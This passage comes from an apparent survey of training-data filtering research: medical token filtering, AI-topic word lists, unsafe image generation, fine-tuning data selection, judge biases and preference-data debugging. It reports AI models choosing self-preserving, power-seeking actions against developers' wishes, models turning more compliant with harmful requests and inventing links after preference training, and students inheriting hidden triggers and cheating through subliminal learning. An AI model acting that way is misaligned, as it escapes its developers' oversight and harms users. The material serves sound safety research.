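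The researchers tested two ways of filtering out medical tokens. With *loss masking*, the model reads the tokens but is not trained to predict them. This keeps sentences intact, although the model may still learn something about the tokens from seeing them in context. With *removal*, a blank marker replaces each medical token, so the model never sees the token, but the text has gaps.

Both methods need a label for every token. Rathi and Radford produced the labels by applying a *sparse autoencoder* to an existing language model. This tool breaks the model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognisable subjects. They found 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activity, to cover whole phrases such as "insert the catheter".

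Running this procedure on all the training text would have cost too much, so the researchers used its labels to train a small classifier. The classifier combines a model that reads text forwards with one that reads it backwards, because the meaning of a word such as "virus" can depend on what comes after it.

Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on the filtered text. They measured the effect of filtering by calculating how much computation a model trained on unfiltered text would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model, token removal was equivalent to cutting computation by a factor of 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering. In a separate comparison of models with 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability.

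The factor of 7,000 may overstate how well the token filter works. The researchers used the same labelling method to remove non-medical tokens from the medical test text, so the test may leave out the kinds of medical token that the filter misses. Their other tests don't have this problem and also favour token filtering, though by less. Document and token filtering both reduced scores on two medical exams to about chance. Token filtering reduced scores more than document filtering did on one of these exams and on a third set of medical questions. The token-filtered model scored slightly lower than the unfiltered model in biology and no lower in other subjects.

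The models were also trained to refuse medical questions, to test whether the filtered ones could recognise the missing subject. The model trained with token removal refused these questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it rarely refused ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

The researchers tested how easily the knowledge returned after filtering and after an established method for making a trained model unlearn a subject. Restoring medical ability took 1.5 times as much text after document filtering as after unlearning, and 13 times as much after token removal. Document filtering had done better in *Deep Ignorance*, where O'Brien and colleagues found that it had a more than tenfold advantage. The studies used different subjects, model sizes and definitions of recovery, so it is unclear how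 much of that advantage would hold elsewhere.

Filtering can also be combined with other measures during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on text without medical content while actively suppressing medical knowledge. To match an unfiltered model on medical articles, a billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much additional text as one trained with filtering alone.

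### When the labels are wrong

Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with their labels on about 11% of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, they flipped some of its decisions at random and trained new models. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, but further increases had less and less effect.

Lowering the threshold can compensate for a poor classifier. The filter then removes nearly all the medical text along with a lot of harmless text, but a large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains. This worked in models with up to 521 million parameters, though the strictest filters made the models worse at everything.

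Rathi and Radford also trained token classifiers by giving each token the label of its whole sentence or document. These labels are much easier to produce, and the classifiers filtered only slightly less well than those trained on labels for individual tokens. In another test, they trained strong classifiers on labels from much weaker ones. The strong token classifier made fewer errors than the weak one that labeled its training data, but the strong document classifier made more errors than its weak counterpart. This may be because a token classifier's training data includes the same word in many contexts, so scattered labeling mistakes cancel out.

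Random flips are a mild kind of error because they are spread across topics. A systematic error could leave most of the text on one disease in the training data, and a model could then learn about that disease well while its average medical score stayed low.

### A word list checked on 230 documents

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, filtered out text about AI because they suspected that a model learns to misbehave partly from text about misbehaving AI systems. They used a list of 685 terms to find it. Some terms, including "OpenAI", "HAL 9000" and "transformer", are enough on their own to remove a document. Others count only in combination, such as "robot" with "dangerous".

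To check the list, the team labelled 529 documents. In 230 of them, an AI or another intelligent non-human being was in conflict with people. The team wanted the list to catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data. The final version removed 9.3% of the main training data and 7.9% of a smaller, higher-quality set used near the end.

Even if the list catches all 230, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/230, or 1.3%, by the same rule that applied to Farahat's job advertisements. In a collection of 400 million documents where one in a hundred is a target, that rate would leave about 52,000 targets in the training data.

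Even this limit is optimistic, because it assumes a fresh random sample, and the team had designed the list to catch these documents. They had also found most of the documents by searching for science-fiction terms or visiting AI safety sites. The sample could easily lack a story about a hostile machine with an invented name, and the list could miss such a story. A better check would apply the finished list to new documents drawn at random, including some that it had passed, as in the two-sided sampling described earlier.

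The list removes a lot of harmless technical writing. "Machine learning", "transformers" and "neural networks" are among the terms that most often trigger it, so it drops ordinary programming guides and research papers. The same rule would presumably drop an article about electrical transformers. Another frequent trigger is the pair "agents" and "risk", which can occur together on a page about insurance. One removed document was a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a free course on professional networking, though the guest had briefly speculated about war with another human-like species.

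Some of these removals were intentional, since the team wanted to remove most discussion of AI, even neutral discussion. They accepted low precision for the experiment and consider the list unsuitable for training a commercial model.

To measure the effect, researchers gave models with 6.9 billion parameters short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which served the AI's own power or survival against its developers' wishes. The unfiltered model chose that action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On questions drawn from a textbook, the rates were 40% and 22%. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems to the unfiltered data had a larger effect, reducing the rate to 9% on the first set of questions and 6% on the textbook questions. Doing both was little better than adding the documents alone.

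For this kind of behaviour, then, adding content may matter more than filtering it out. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is better at removing precise knowledge than at preventing tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. They tested another group's model that was trained on text without toxic and harmful content. It was only slightly harder than an unfiltered model to train into harmful behaviour, and easier to mislead with examples in the prompt.

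### Unsafe images from safe training data

Image models are a harder test of what filtering can achieve. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on collections with different shares of unsafe images. They used a classifier called LlavaGuard to label images as unsafe under nine categories, including violence, nudity, hate and self-harm. They then gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them meant to produce unsafe images, and used LlavaGuard to classify the results.

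| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5.0% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Filtering helped, with no measurable loss in image quality. But a model trained on images the classifier had rated entirely safe still produced unsafe images about a sixth of the time. This happened almost only when the prompt was meant to elicit them. With ordinary prompts, the rate was about 1% for every model.

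The classifier may have missed some unsafe training images. Friedrich and colleagues tested this by training on images that four different classifiers all rated safe. They also tried real images from the web, because the original images were made by other AI models.

| Training images, all rated safe | Number | Unsafe share of generated images |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 7.85 million | 16.6% |
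| One classifier, smaller sample | 769,000 | 15.3% |
| Four classifiers | 6.69 million | 13.6% |
| Four classifiers, smaller sample | 769,000 | 13.8% |
| One classifier, real images | 1.49 million | 23.1% |

Missed images can explain only part of the 16.6%. Among the images that LlavaGuard passed, at least two of the other three classifiers rated 1.0% as unsafe. In the first experiment, raising the unsafe share from zero to 1.2% added 4 points, so these missed images might account for 3 or 4 points. That is about the size of the drop when all four classifiers had to agree. Unsafe images that all four overlook could account for more.

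The higher rate for real images is harder to interpret. Real images may teach a model to draw bodies and injuries more convincingly, but LlavaGuard may also miss more unsafe images among them. The researchers did not repeat the four-classifier check on the real images.

The exact rates also depend on which classifier is used to assess the output. For the model trained on images that LlavaGuard rated safe, the four classifiers gave rates between 9.2% and 19.3%. All four ranked the models in the same order, so the benefit of filtering is more certain than the amount of unsafe output that remains afterwards.

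Part of the remaining risk comes from the *text encoder*, the component that turns a prompt into numbers for the image generator. It has its own training data, which filtering the images doesn't change. Replacing the encoder with one trained to suppress unsafe concepts reduced the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%.

Later training weakened the protection. The researchers fine-tuned each model on a small collection of attractive images, all of which the four classifiers rated safe. The rate for the model with the cleanest training data rose by 8.7 points, to 25.3%. It remained safer than the models with more unsafe training data, but its advantage over the worst of them shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9. Friedrich and colleagues think that the fine-tuning made the models better at drawing in general, including at drawing what unsafe prompts asked for. Screening the fine-tuning images more strictly would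 not prevent this. (It is a different problem from harmless-looking data that carries a trait of the model that produced it, which a later section covers.)

### Why text and images may differ

Filtering brought biology scores close to chance, but image models trained on filtered data still produced a good deal of unsafe material. The most likely reason is that an image generator can build an unsafe picture from harmless parts. A model that has learned to draw people, fists and angry faces from separate safe images has most of what it needs to draw a fight. Friedrich and colleagues reached this explanation by ruling out others and did not test it directly.

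A biology question usually depends on a particular fact, such as which mutation researchers observed in an experiment. A model can't easily work that out from general knowledge, and few documents contain it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that removing those documents can remove the knowledge. Text filters still have to catch nearly all of them, because a model can learn from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some French from scattered phrases in English web pages.

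The differences between categories in the image results also fit this explanation. Nudity and sexual content in the output rose most consistently with the unsafe share of the training data, perhaps because a model needs examples to learn what they look like. Hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship to that share. Whether a picture is hateful often depends on how ordinary elements appear together, and filtering out unsafe examples doesn't remove those elements.

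The tests also differ, because each biology question has one correct answer, while an image counts as unsafe if it falls anywhere in a broad category. A closer comparison would be to ask an image model for something specific, such as the face of a person who appears nowhere in its training data.

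## Scoring fine-tuning examples, compared with random choice

Developers often have many more candidate examples for fine-tuning than they want to use. They can score the candidates and keep the highest-scoring ones, or pick at random. Random choice takes almost no work and roughly preserves the pool's mix of subjects. A scoring method is worth running only if it beats a random selection of the same size, which many methods fail to do.

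### Asking a model to rate each example

A judge for fine-tuning data usually reads an instruction together with its answer, rather than a single text as it would when rating web pages. An early example is *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), which filtered Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model. The researchers gave ChatGPT each instruction, any accompanying input and the response, and asked for an accuracy score from 0 to 5, followed by an explanation. After looking at the distribution of scores, they set the threshold at 4.5, which kept 9,229 examples, or 18%.

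They then trained models with 7 billion parameters on the top-rated examples, on an equal number of random ones, and on the whole set.

| Test | Random 9,229 | Top-rated 9,229 | All 52,002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 31.9 | 33.8 | 33.0 |
| DROP (reading) | 25.9 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 11.6 | 12.2 | 11.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 36.9 | 38.8 | 40.9 |

Training on the top-rated examples gave higher scores than training on random ones on every test, but by less than two points. In coding, the gain was about one more solved problem out of 164. The filter had also removed coding examples more often than others, keeping 85 out of 718, or 12%. Chen and colleagues think this is why their model had no advantage in coding over the original Alpaca model in a skill-by-skill comparison.

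Recent filters use finer scales. *LegalOne* (2026) has a model rate examples of legal reasoning from 1 to 10 on several dimensions, and drops an example if any score is below 7. *DKL* (2026) filters question-and-answer pairs for a test and keeps only those rated 10 out of 10. This removed about 71% of the pairs that people had marked as ill-formed. The remaining ill-formed pairs had all scored 10, so a stricter threshold could not have removed them.

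### Scoring an example by its effect on a target task

Another approach estimates how much training on an example would help with a particular task. It uses the *gradient* of the loss, a list of numbers showing how the loss would change if each of the model's parameters increased slightly. In the simplest form of training, each step moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction. If *g* is the gradient for a candidate example, *t* is the gradient for an example of the target task, and *η* is the step size, a step on the candidate changes the parameters by −*ηg*. For small steps,

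change in target loss ≈ −*η* (*t* · *g*).

The inner product *t* · *g* multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. A positive score means that training on the candidate should also reduce the loss on the target.

Take a model with only two parameters and a target gradient of (1, 0).

| Candidate | Gradient | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.99 |
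| B | (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 | −0.45 |
| C | (1.5, 2) | 1.5 | 0.60 |

With a step size of 0.1, training on A lowers the target loss by about 0.08, and training on B raises it by about 0.05. C has the highest inner product because its gradient is large, even though that gradient points less directly toward the target than A's does.

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found this problem in practice in *LESS*. An example's gradient is an average over the tokens in its answer, and this average tends to be smaller for long answers. Ranking by inner product therefore favoured short examples, and models trained on them did markedly worse. LESS instead ranks by cosine similarity, which divides the inner product by the sizes of both gradients and puts A first.

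The full method has four steps:

1. Train the model briefly on a random 5% of the pool, saving a copy after each of four passes.
2. For each saved copy, calculate the training step that each candidate would cause, and compress it to 8,192 numbers.
3. Compare these steps with the average gradient of a few examples from each part of the target task, and add up the cosines across the copies, weighted by step size.
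4. Give each candidate its best score on any part of the task, and keep the top 5%.

When choosing from a pool of about 270,000 examples, LESS beat random selection by 2.6 to 3.7 points on three tests with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. With the 13-billion version, the gains ranged from 0.6 to 3.6 points.

Gradient scores and judge ratings can conflict. In *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), GPT-4o rated program code for educational value. A gradient-based estimate of how much the code would help tended to fall as the ratings rose from 1 to 4, although it rose on at least one task.

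### When random choice wins

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested selection methods on much larger pools than earlier studies had used. They chose 10,000 examples for each of seven tests, first from a pool of 200,000 and then from the full 5.8 million. They also chose a single set of 326,000 examples for all seven tests together. The table gives average scores for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters.

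| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced by source | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Instruction-following difficulty | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | – | – |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

"Highest loss" picks the examples the model predicts worst. Instruction-following difficulty picks examples where the instruction does little to help the model predict the answer. RDS+ embeds each example using the model's internal activity and picks those close to examples of the target task. LESS required too much compute to run on the full pool.

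Both difficulty scores did worse than random choice, and their selections of 10,000 examples were worse when the pool was larger. Selecting 10,000 examples means keeping the top 5% of the small pool but only the top 0.2% of the large one, and filtering that strictly by a weak proxy probably selects more oddities, much as Gao found with web text. RDS+ improved because a larger pool contains more examples that resemble the target. But computing embeddings for 5.8 million examples takes so much computing power that RDS+ was worthwhile only when the team selected about 326,000 examples or more. Below that, a developer would do better to use the same computing power to train on more random examples.

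RDS+ kept its advantage with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and 939,000 examples from another pool, but it beat balanced random choice by only 1.4 points. Earlier, in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024), Xia, Yu and colleagues tested methods in which a model scores data without help from a stronger one. Most of these methods did not clearly beat random choice on two large pools, one with a million examples. Selecting by length improved results more consistently.

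Selection has a larger advantage over random choice when the budget is small. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested budgets of 500 to 10,000 examples and averaged the random baseline over three draws. Selection by LESS gradients did best on three of five tasks, but random choice often caught up as the budget grew. The paper also proves, under simplifying assumptions, that an upper limit on the advantage of targeted selection falls as the budget grows. With a different pool, no way of picking examples from the gradient scores was consistently better at small or large budgets.

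Random choice does well partly because it keeps the variety of the pool. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, compared random choice with five difficulty scores on three sets of multiple-choice questions, keeping between 1% and 75% of the data. Random choice was often the best method. To find out why, they grouped similar examples into clusters and measured how much each selection's mix of clusters differed from the pool's. Random selections differed least, and accuracy tended to be lower when the difference was larger (correlations of −0.71 to −0.90). Selection size may explain some of this correlation, because smaller selections tend to have both a less representative mix and lower accuracy.

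Pandia and colleagues then divided the data into as many clusters as they wanted examples and took one from each. This method did about as well as random choice on the question sets. On Tülu 3, a pool that covers many subjects, the method beat every other one when they kept only a small share of the data.

Selecting examples by gradient score can sharply reduce their variety. In *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026), the 1,000 highest-scoring examples were all grade-school mathematics problems of similar length, with none of the general instructions in the pool. A model trained on them scored 26.3% on a mathematics test, compared with 38.9% for random examples. Random examples matched for length also did worse on average than ordinary random ones, so the researchers conclude that length explains part of the loss. They attribute the rest to the missing general instructions. Selecting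 within separate groups of examples fixed the problem and beat both random baselines.

Duplicates cause a related problem. Two copies of A in the toy example would both score 0.8, although the second would teach the model less. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a term to the standard score for how examples affect one another. The standard score did worse than random choice on most of seven tasks, and the corrected score did better than random choice on all seven.

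Other recent results favour selection. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) beat random choice with 8,192 examples, though the gain was small when the pool and the target came from the same source. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that examples filtered by a DeepSeek-V3 judge were generally better than random ones, and *Data-DPO* (2026) found clear gains for image-and-text data when keeping 5% to 15% of the pool. Selection seems most useful when the budget is small, the pool is mixed, and the developer has examples of the target task. There is less to gain if the pool resembles the target.

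### Biases of model judges

A judge used as a filter passes its biases on to the training data, including any bias towards long answers. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges and people rated how verbose the same responses were. The judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with length, while the human ratings had a correlation of 0.44. This shows that judges rely on length more than people do when rating verbosity, but not that they prefer long answers. Selecting by length can improve a model, so a judge that did favour long answers might beat random choice without recognising quality.

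To isolate style, researchers can change the wording and keep the content, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did with their Wikipedia-style rewrites.

Judges may also favour their own output, but a judge that gives itself high marks may simply have written better answers. To account for this, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how different judges rank the same answers to medical questions. Because it uses ranks, a judge that gives every answer a high score doesn't look biased for that reason alone. Judges ranked their own answers 0.32 to 2.94 places higher than outside judges did. The two GPT judges had the largest bias, although their answers ranked only second and fourth overall.

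The same training shapes how a model writes and how it grades, so some of this gap could appear even if the judge didn't recognise its own writing. Either way, a filter would let through too many of the judge's own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which used scores from three other models as its reference, found that response style and the judge's later training data both affect the size of the bias.

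Apparent self-preference can also disappear when researchers control for quality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that ten judges scored their own choices differently from those of others. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and left out two judges that barely distinguished good from bad, no preference for their own remained. With all ten judges included, the average effect was not significant, but individual judges varied a lot.

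A model often misjudges answers to questions it cannot answer itself, so when it votes for its own wrong answer, it may simply be unable to identify the right one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares these votes with the same judge's votes for wrong answers from a similarly capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines a wider form of the bias, a preference for models from the judge's own family.

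A developer can reduce the risk by choosing a judge from a different family than the model that wrote the data. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), for example, uses GPT-5.4 to filter programming problems written by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### A fair comparison with random choice

To test a selection method fairly, researchers should change only which examples the model sees. *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026) keeps the pool, the number of examples, the training settings and the random seed the same for every method. It warns that using more examples also means more training steps, so any improvement may simply come from longer training.

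Two sets with the same number of examples can contain very different amounts of text. If a judge picks 5,000 answers averaging 600 tokens, that set contains 3 million tokens, while 5,000 random answers averaging 200 tokens contain 1 million. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) matches methods by total tokens as closely as possible. Another useful baseline is a random set of examples similar in length to the judge's picks. If a model trained on that set performs as well, the developer can sort by length instead of paying for a judge.

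Random choice also needs several draws, because a single one may score well by luck. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) measured this variation in pretraining. For a model with 3.3 billion parameters, scores had a standard deviation of 0.45 points across three random selections, but only 0.09 when only the training seed changed. Repeating the training on one random selection would have missed most of the variation. For a smaller model, the training seed mattered more.

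The final evaluation should not rely on the model that chose the data or on a closely related one. In *AlpaGasus*, ChatGPT selected the examples and GPT-4, another OpenAI model, graded many of the results. Chen and colleagues also asked people to compare their model's answers to 160 prompts with those of a model trained on all of Alpaca. Their model won 63 comparisons, lost 33 and tied 64, but this doesn't show an advantage over random selection because neither model was trained on a random subset.

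An evaluation can mislead even if its judge had no part in selecting the training examples. In the 326,000-example experiment by Ivison and colleagues, models trained on examples chosen by instruction-following difficulty scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, where a model judge grades the answers, compared with 43.2 for models trained on a balanced random choice. On SQuAD, a reading test with known answers, the difficulty-based models scored 17.0 and the random-choice models 87.9. AlpacaEval alone would have made the difficulty method look much better than random choice. The researchers note that training on text from GPT models tends to raise AlpacaEval scores.

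### Predicting what preference data will teach

Many developers also fine-tune on *preference data*, which pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The model can learn any trait that tends to distinguish the two, including habits nobody wanted. Training and testing a model reveals such habits only if someone thinks to test for them.

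Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, released *Predictive Data Debugging* in June 2026 to try to identify them before training. It applied the method to Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. The accompanying paper, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), describes the method. Like Rathi and Radford, the team uses a sparse autoencoder to find features in a model's activity. They group related features, and group the preference pairs by topic. Within each topic, they measure which features appear more often in chosen answers than in rejected ones, then subtract the difference found in the rest of the data. This corrects for differences that may exist across the whole dataset, such as chosen answers being longer. They keep a result only if the difference is in the same direction in both halves of the data.

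To check the predictions, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and compared its answers before and after training. The predicted changes in features accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual ones (an R² of 0.9). A second version of the method, which looks for changes in response to particular kinds of prompt, had an R² of 0.58, perhaps because some of those kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data. Both tests used prompts from Dolci and the same kind of features for the prediction and the result. They are good evidence that the method predicts broad shifts on familiar prompts, but they don't mean that it predicts 90% of new behaviours.

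The team therefore tested some behaviours separately. The method had found pairs in which the chosen answer went along with a harmful request set in a fictional world and the rejected answer refused. After DPO, the model complied with more harmful requests on standard safety tests. It also refused fewer harmless ones, so part of the change was a general drop in refusals. The model became more likely to praise users who asked nonsensical physics questions. It also supplied more links on sensitive topics, and nearly all the ones the team inspected were invented. Goodfire also found a cluster that few people would think to test for, made up of stories about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond.

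In another check, the researchers planted references to goblins in 5% of the training data at two stages, and the model began mentioning goblins in about half its answers. They reduced these mentions with several methods, including filtering out the relevant tokens. They built the detector from examples of the planted trait, so the experiment is better evidence that the approach can repair a known problem than that it can find an unknown one. Ai2, the institute that made Dolci, also describes Goodfire using the method to trace a known regression to its source.

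Finding a problem was often easier than fixing it. For four behaviours tied to particular prompts, including the physics praise and the fish stories, the best repair reduced the behaviour on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Filtering out the fish stories did not fully stop the model from becoming more willing to write them. Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger group of similar stories in data from an earlier fine-tuning stage, and suspect that other preference pairs strengthened what the model had already learned there.

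## Traits that pass through content filters

In *subliminal learning*, a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from data that has nothing to do with the trait, even after a filter has removed every visible reference to it. Unlike the fish stories, which resembled the unwanted habit, none of the examples in this data resemble the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026.

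### Owls in number lists

The original experiment works like this:

1. The researchers give the teacher a *system prompt*, an instruction placed before the conversation, which tells it that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers, such as 192, 437, 362, with up to ten more.
3. A filter drops every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
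4. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but never sees the system prompt.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that models trained on the output of a teacher model that preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Cloud's team also found the effect with program code and worked mathematics. A teacher fine-tuned to behave badly passed on its misbehaviour through number lists, even after the researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

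The filter in step 3 kept only well-formed lists of numbers, as intended, so people labelling a random sample of the kept items would find none that were wrongly admitted. A filter for dangerous knowledge can work because particular documents contain the knowledge, but here the trait lies in slight preferences spread over the whole dataset. Suppose the system prompt raises the teacher's chance of writing 347 from 0.10% to 0.12%. Nobody could detect this from one list, but in a million numbers 347 would appear about 1,200 times instead of 1,000. A student trained to predict the lists learns such differences. Because it shares the teacher's parameters, the adjustments that reproduce the numbers also tend to reproduce the liking for owls.

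*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) shows that the lists can contain enough information to identify the teacher's prompt. When the original model predicts the lists under some system prompt, its average loss is again the unpredictability of the text plus a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher's answers to those the model would give under that prompt. The divergence is zero for the teacher's own prompt, so no other prompt can give a lower loss. The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data, but the pattern also appeared in filtered sets of 10,000 lists, where the loss averaged 0.410 with the teacher's prompt and 0.516 with the model's default prompt.

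A filter that looked for unusual number frequencies would catch only part of the signal. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only their frequencies. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In earlier studies of larger chat models, shuffling the numbers nearly removed the effect, which suggests that order matters more in those models.

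The link between an animal and its numbers also seems to be mostly accidental. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to a model's parameters and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. If the link depended on meaning, as with cats and nine lives, the noise should have weakened it. Instead, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They tried only one version of this test, but the result suggests that filtering out a list of suspicious numbers is unlikely to work.

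### Paraphrases, summaries and new abilities

Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences whose meaning was fixed in advance. They gave GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt telling it to love an animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A model judge scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the researchers dropped any that scored 0.95 or less or contained words related to the animal. They compared students trained on the remaining paraphrases with students trained on paraphrases from a teacher that had no system prompt.

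| Animal | Gain, unrelated sentences | Gain, sentences against the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points | 18.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points | 12.8 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points (not significant) | – |
| Elephant | 2.6 points | – |
| Wolf | 2.1 points | – |

For the last column, the teacher paraphrased insults to its favourite animal, such as the claim that dolphins are "vicious bullies". The insults made almost no difference to the gains. A second judge rejected only about 2% of the accepted paraphrases, and among those the researchers found nine that softened or reversed an insult. No person checked the full set of paraphrases, so the teacher may have left slight traces of warmth that both judges missed. The researchers chose dolphins and eagles for this test because those animals had already shown strong effects.

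In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) passed animal preferences through eight kinds of task not used for this before, including lists of names, colours and minerals, two kinds of step-by-step reasoning, and news summaries. Lists of names strongly transmitted preferences for all nine animals. Summaries transmitted a preference for whales almost every time but never one for giraffes, and the researchers don't know why. After training on reasoning, student models showed little of the preference unless the question also asked them to reason. An auditor who tested only for giraffes, or only with short questions, would have wrongly cleared some of these datasets.

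The effect extends beyond tastes that a one-line prompt could produce to skills such as counting letters. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in strings of words, had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, and filtered out anything about counting or spelling. A student trained on the answers improved its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. A different fine-tuning set-up raised the student's score to 59.8%.

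The team also trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random parameters, a task that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in the outputs and its student's explained 38%, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula. The ability transferred only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens. A student trained on the text alone explained none of the variation.

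The same team used number lists to pass on a hidden rule to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for the others. Another teacher cheated at a chess game, and its students tried to cheat in 58% of games, up from 11%. These tasks are artificial and the set-ups favoured transfer, so the results show that such transfer is possible, but not how often it happens in commercial training.

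### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

Most experiments on open models use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter. LoRA keeps the model's large tables of parameters fixed and learns a correction to each. The correction is the product of two thin tables, whose width is called the *rank*. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 learns 64,000.

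In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA's restriction to low-rank updates. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number lists at many ranks. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves transferred best at rank 64. Transfer was weaker at lower and higher ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning.

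The researchers also found that the student usually shows the trait only when it is tested with the same system prompt it was trained with. One student named wolves in 50.4% of answers with its training prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. Most of the effect remained when the researchers applied the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt.

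In November, Feng, Springer and colleagues replied in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) that the comparison of ranks was unfair, because Nief's team had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank, and low ranks need larger steps. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the peak in the middle disappeared and transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

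Repeating the same lists was no substitute for adding new ones. Higher-rank students still showed less of the preference after 40 passes over the same 10,000 lists than students did after two passes over 25,800. Feng and colleagues think that a student can memorise a small set, while a large one makes it easier to learn whatever produced the lists. They reported results for each rank at the learning rate that gave the most transfer, so their figures are closer to a worst case than to what a developer would get by default.

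Tang and colleagues found transfer under full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. The table compares the evidence.

| Study | Models | Fine-tuning | Compared with | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 4B | LoRA and full | Untrained model | Transfer depends on rank settings and on matching prompts |
| Feng and colleagues | Mainly Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA and full | Untrained model | Full fine-tuning transfers a trait, given enough lists |
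| Tang and colleagues | Mainly Pythia-160M | LoRA and full | Students of an unbiased teacher | LoRA is unnecessary in a small model |
| Gisler and colleagues | GPT-4.1 nano | OpenAI's undisclosed method | Students of an unbiased teacher | Faithful paraphrases can carry a trait |
| Egan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | Students of an unbiased teacher | Many kinds of task can carry a trait |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Three Qwen models | LoRA | Mostly students of an unmodified teacher | Abilities can transfer too |

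Student models trained on number lists from an unbiased teacher are a better control than a model not trained on number lists. Training on any number lists might shift a model's answers about animals, and a model without that training would not show the shift.

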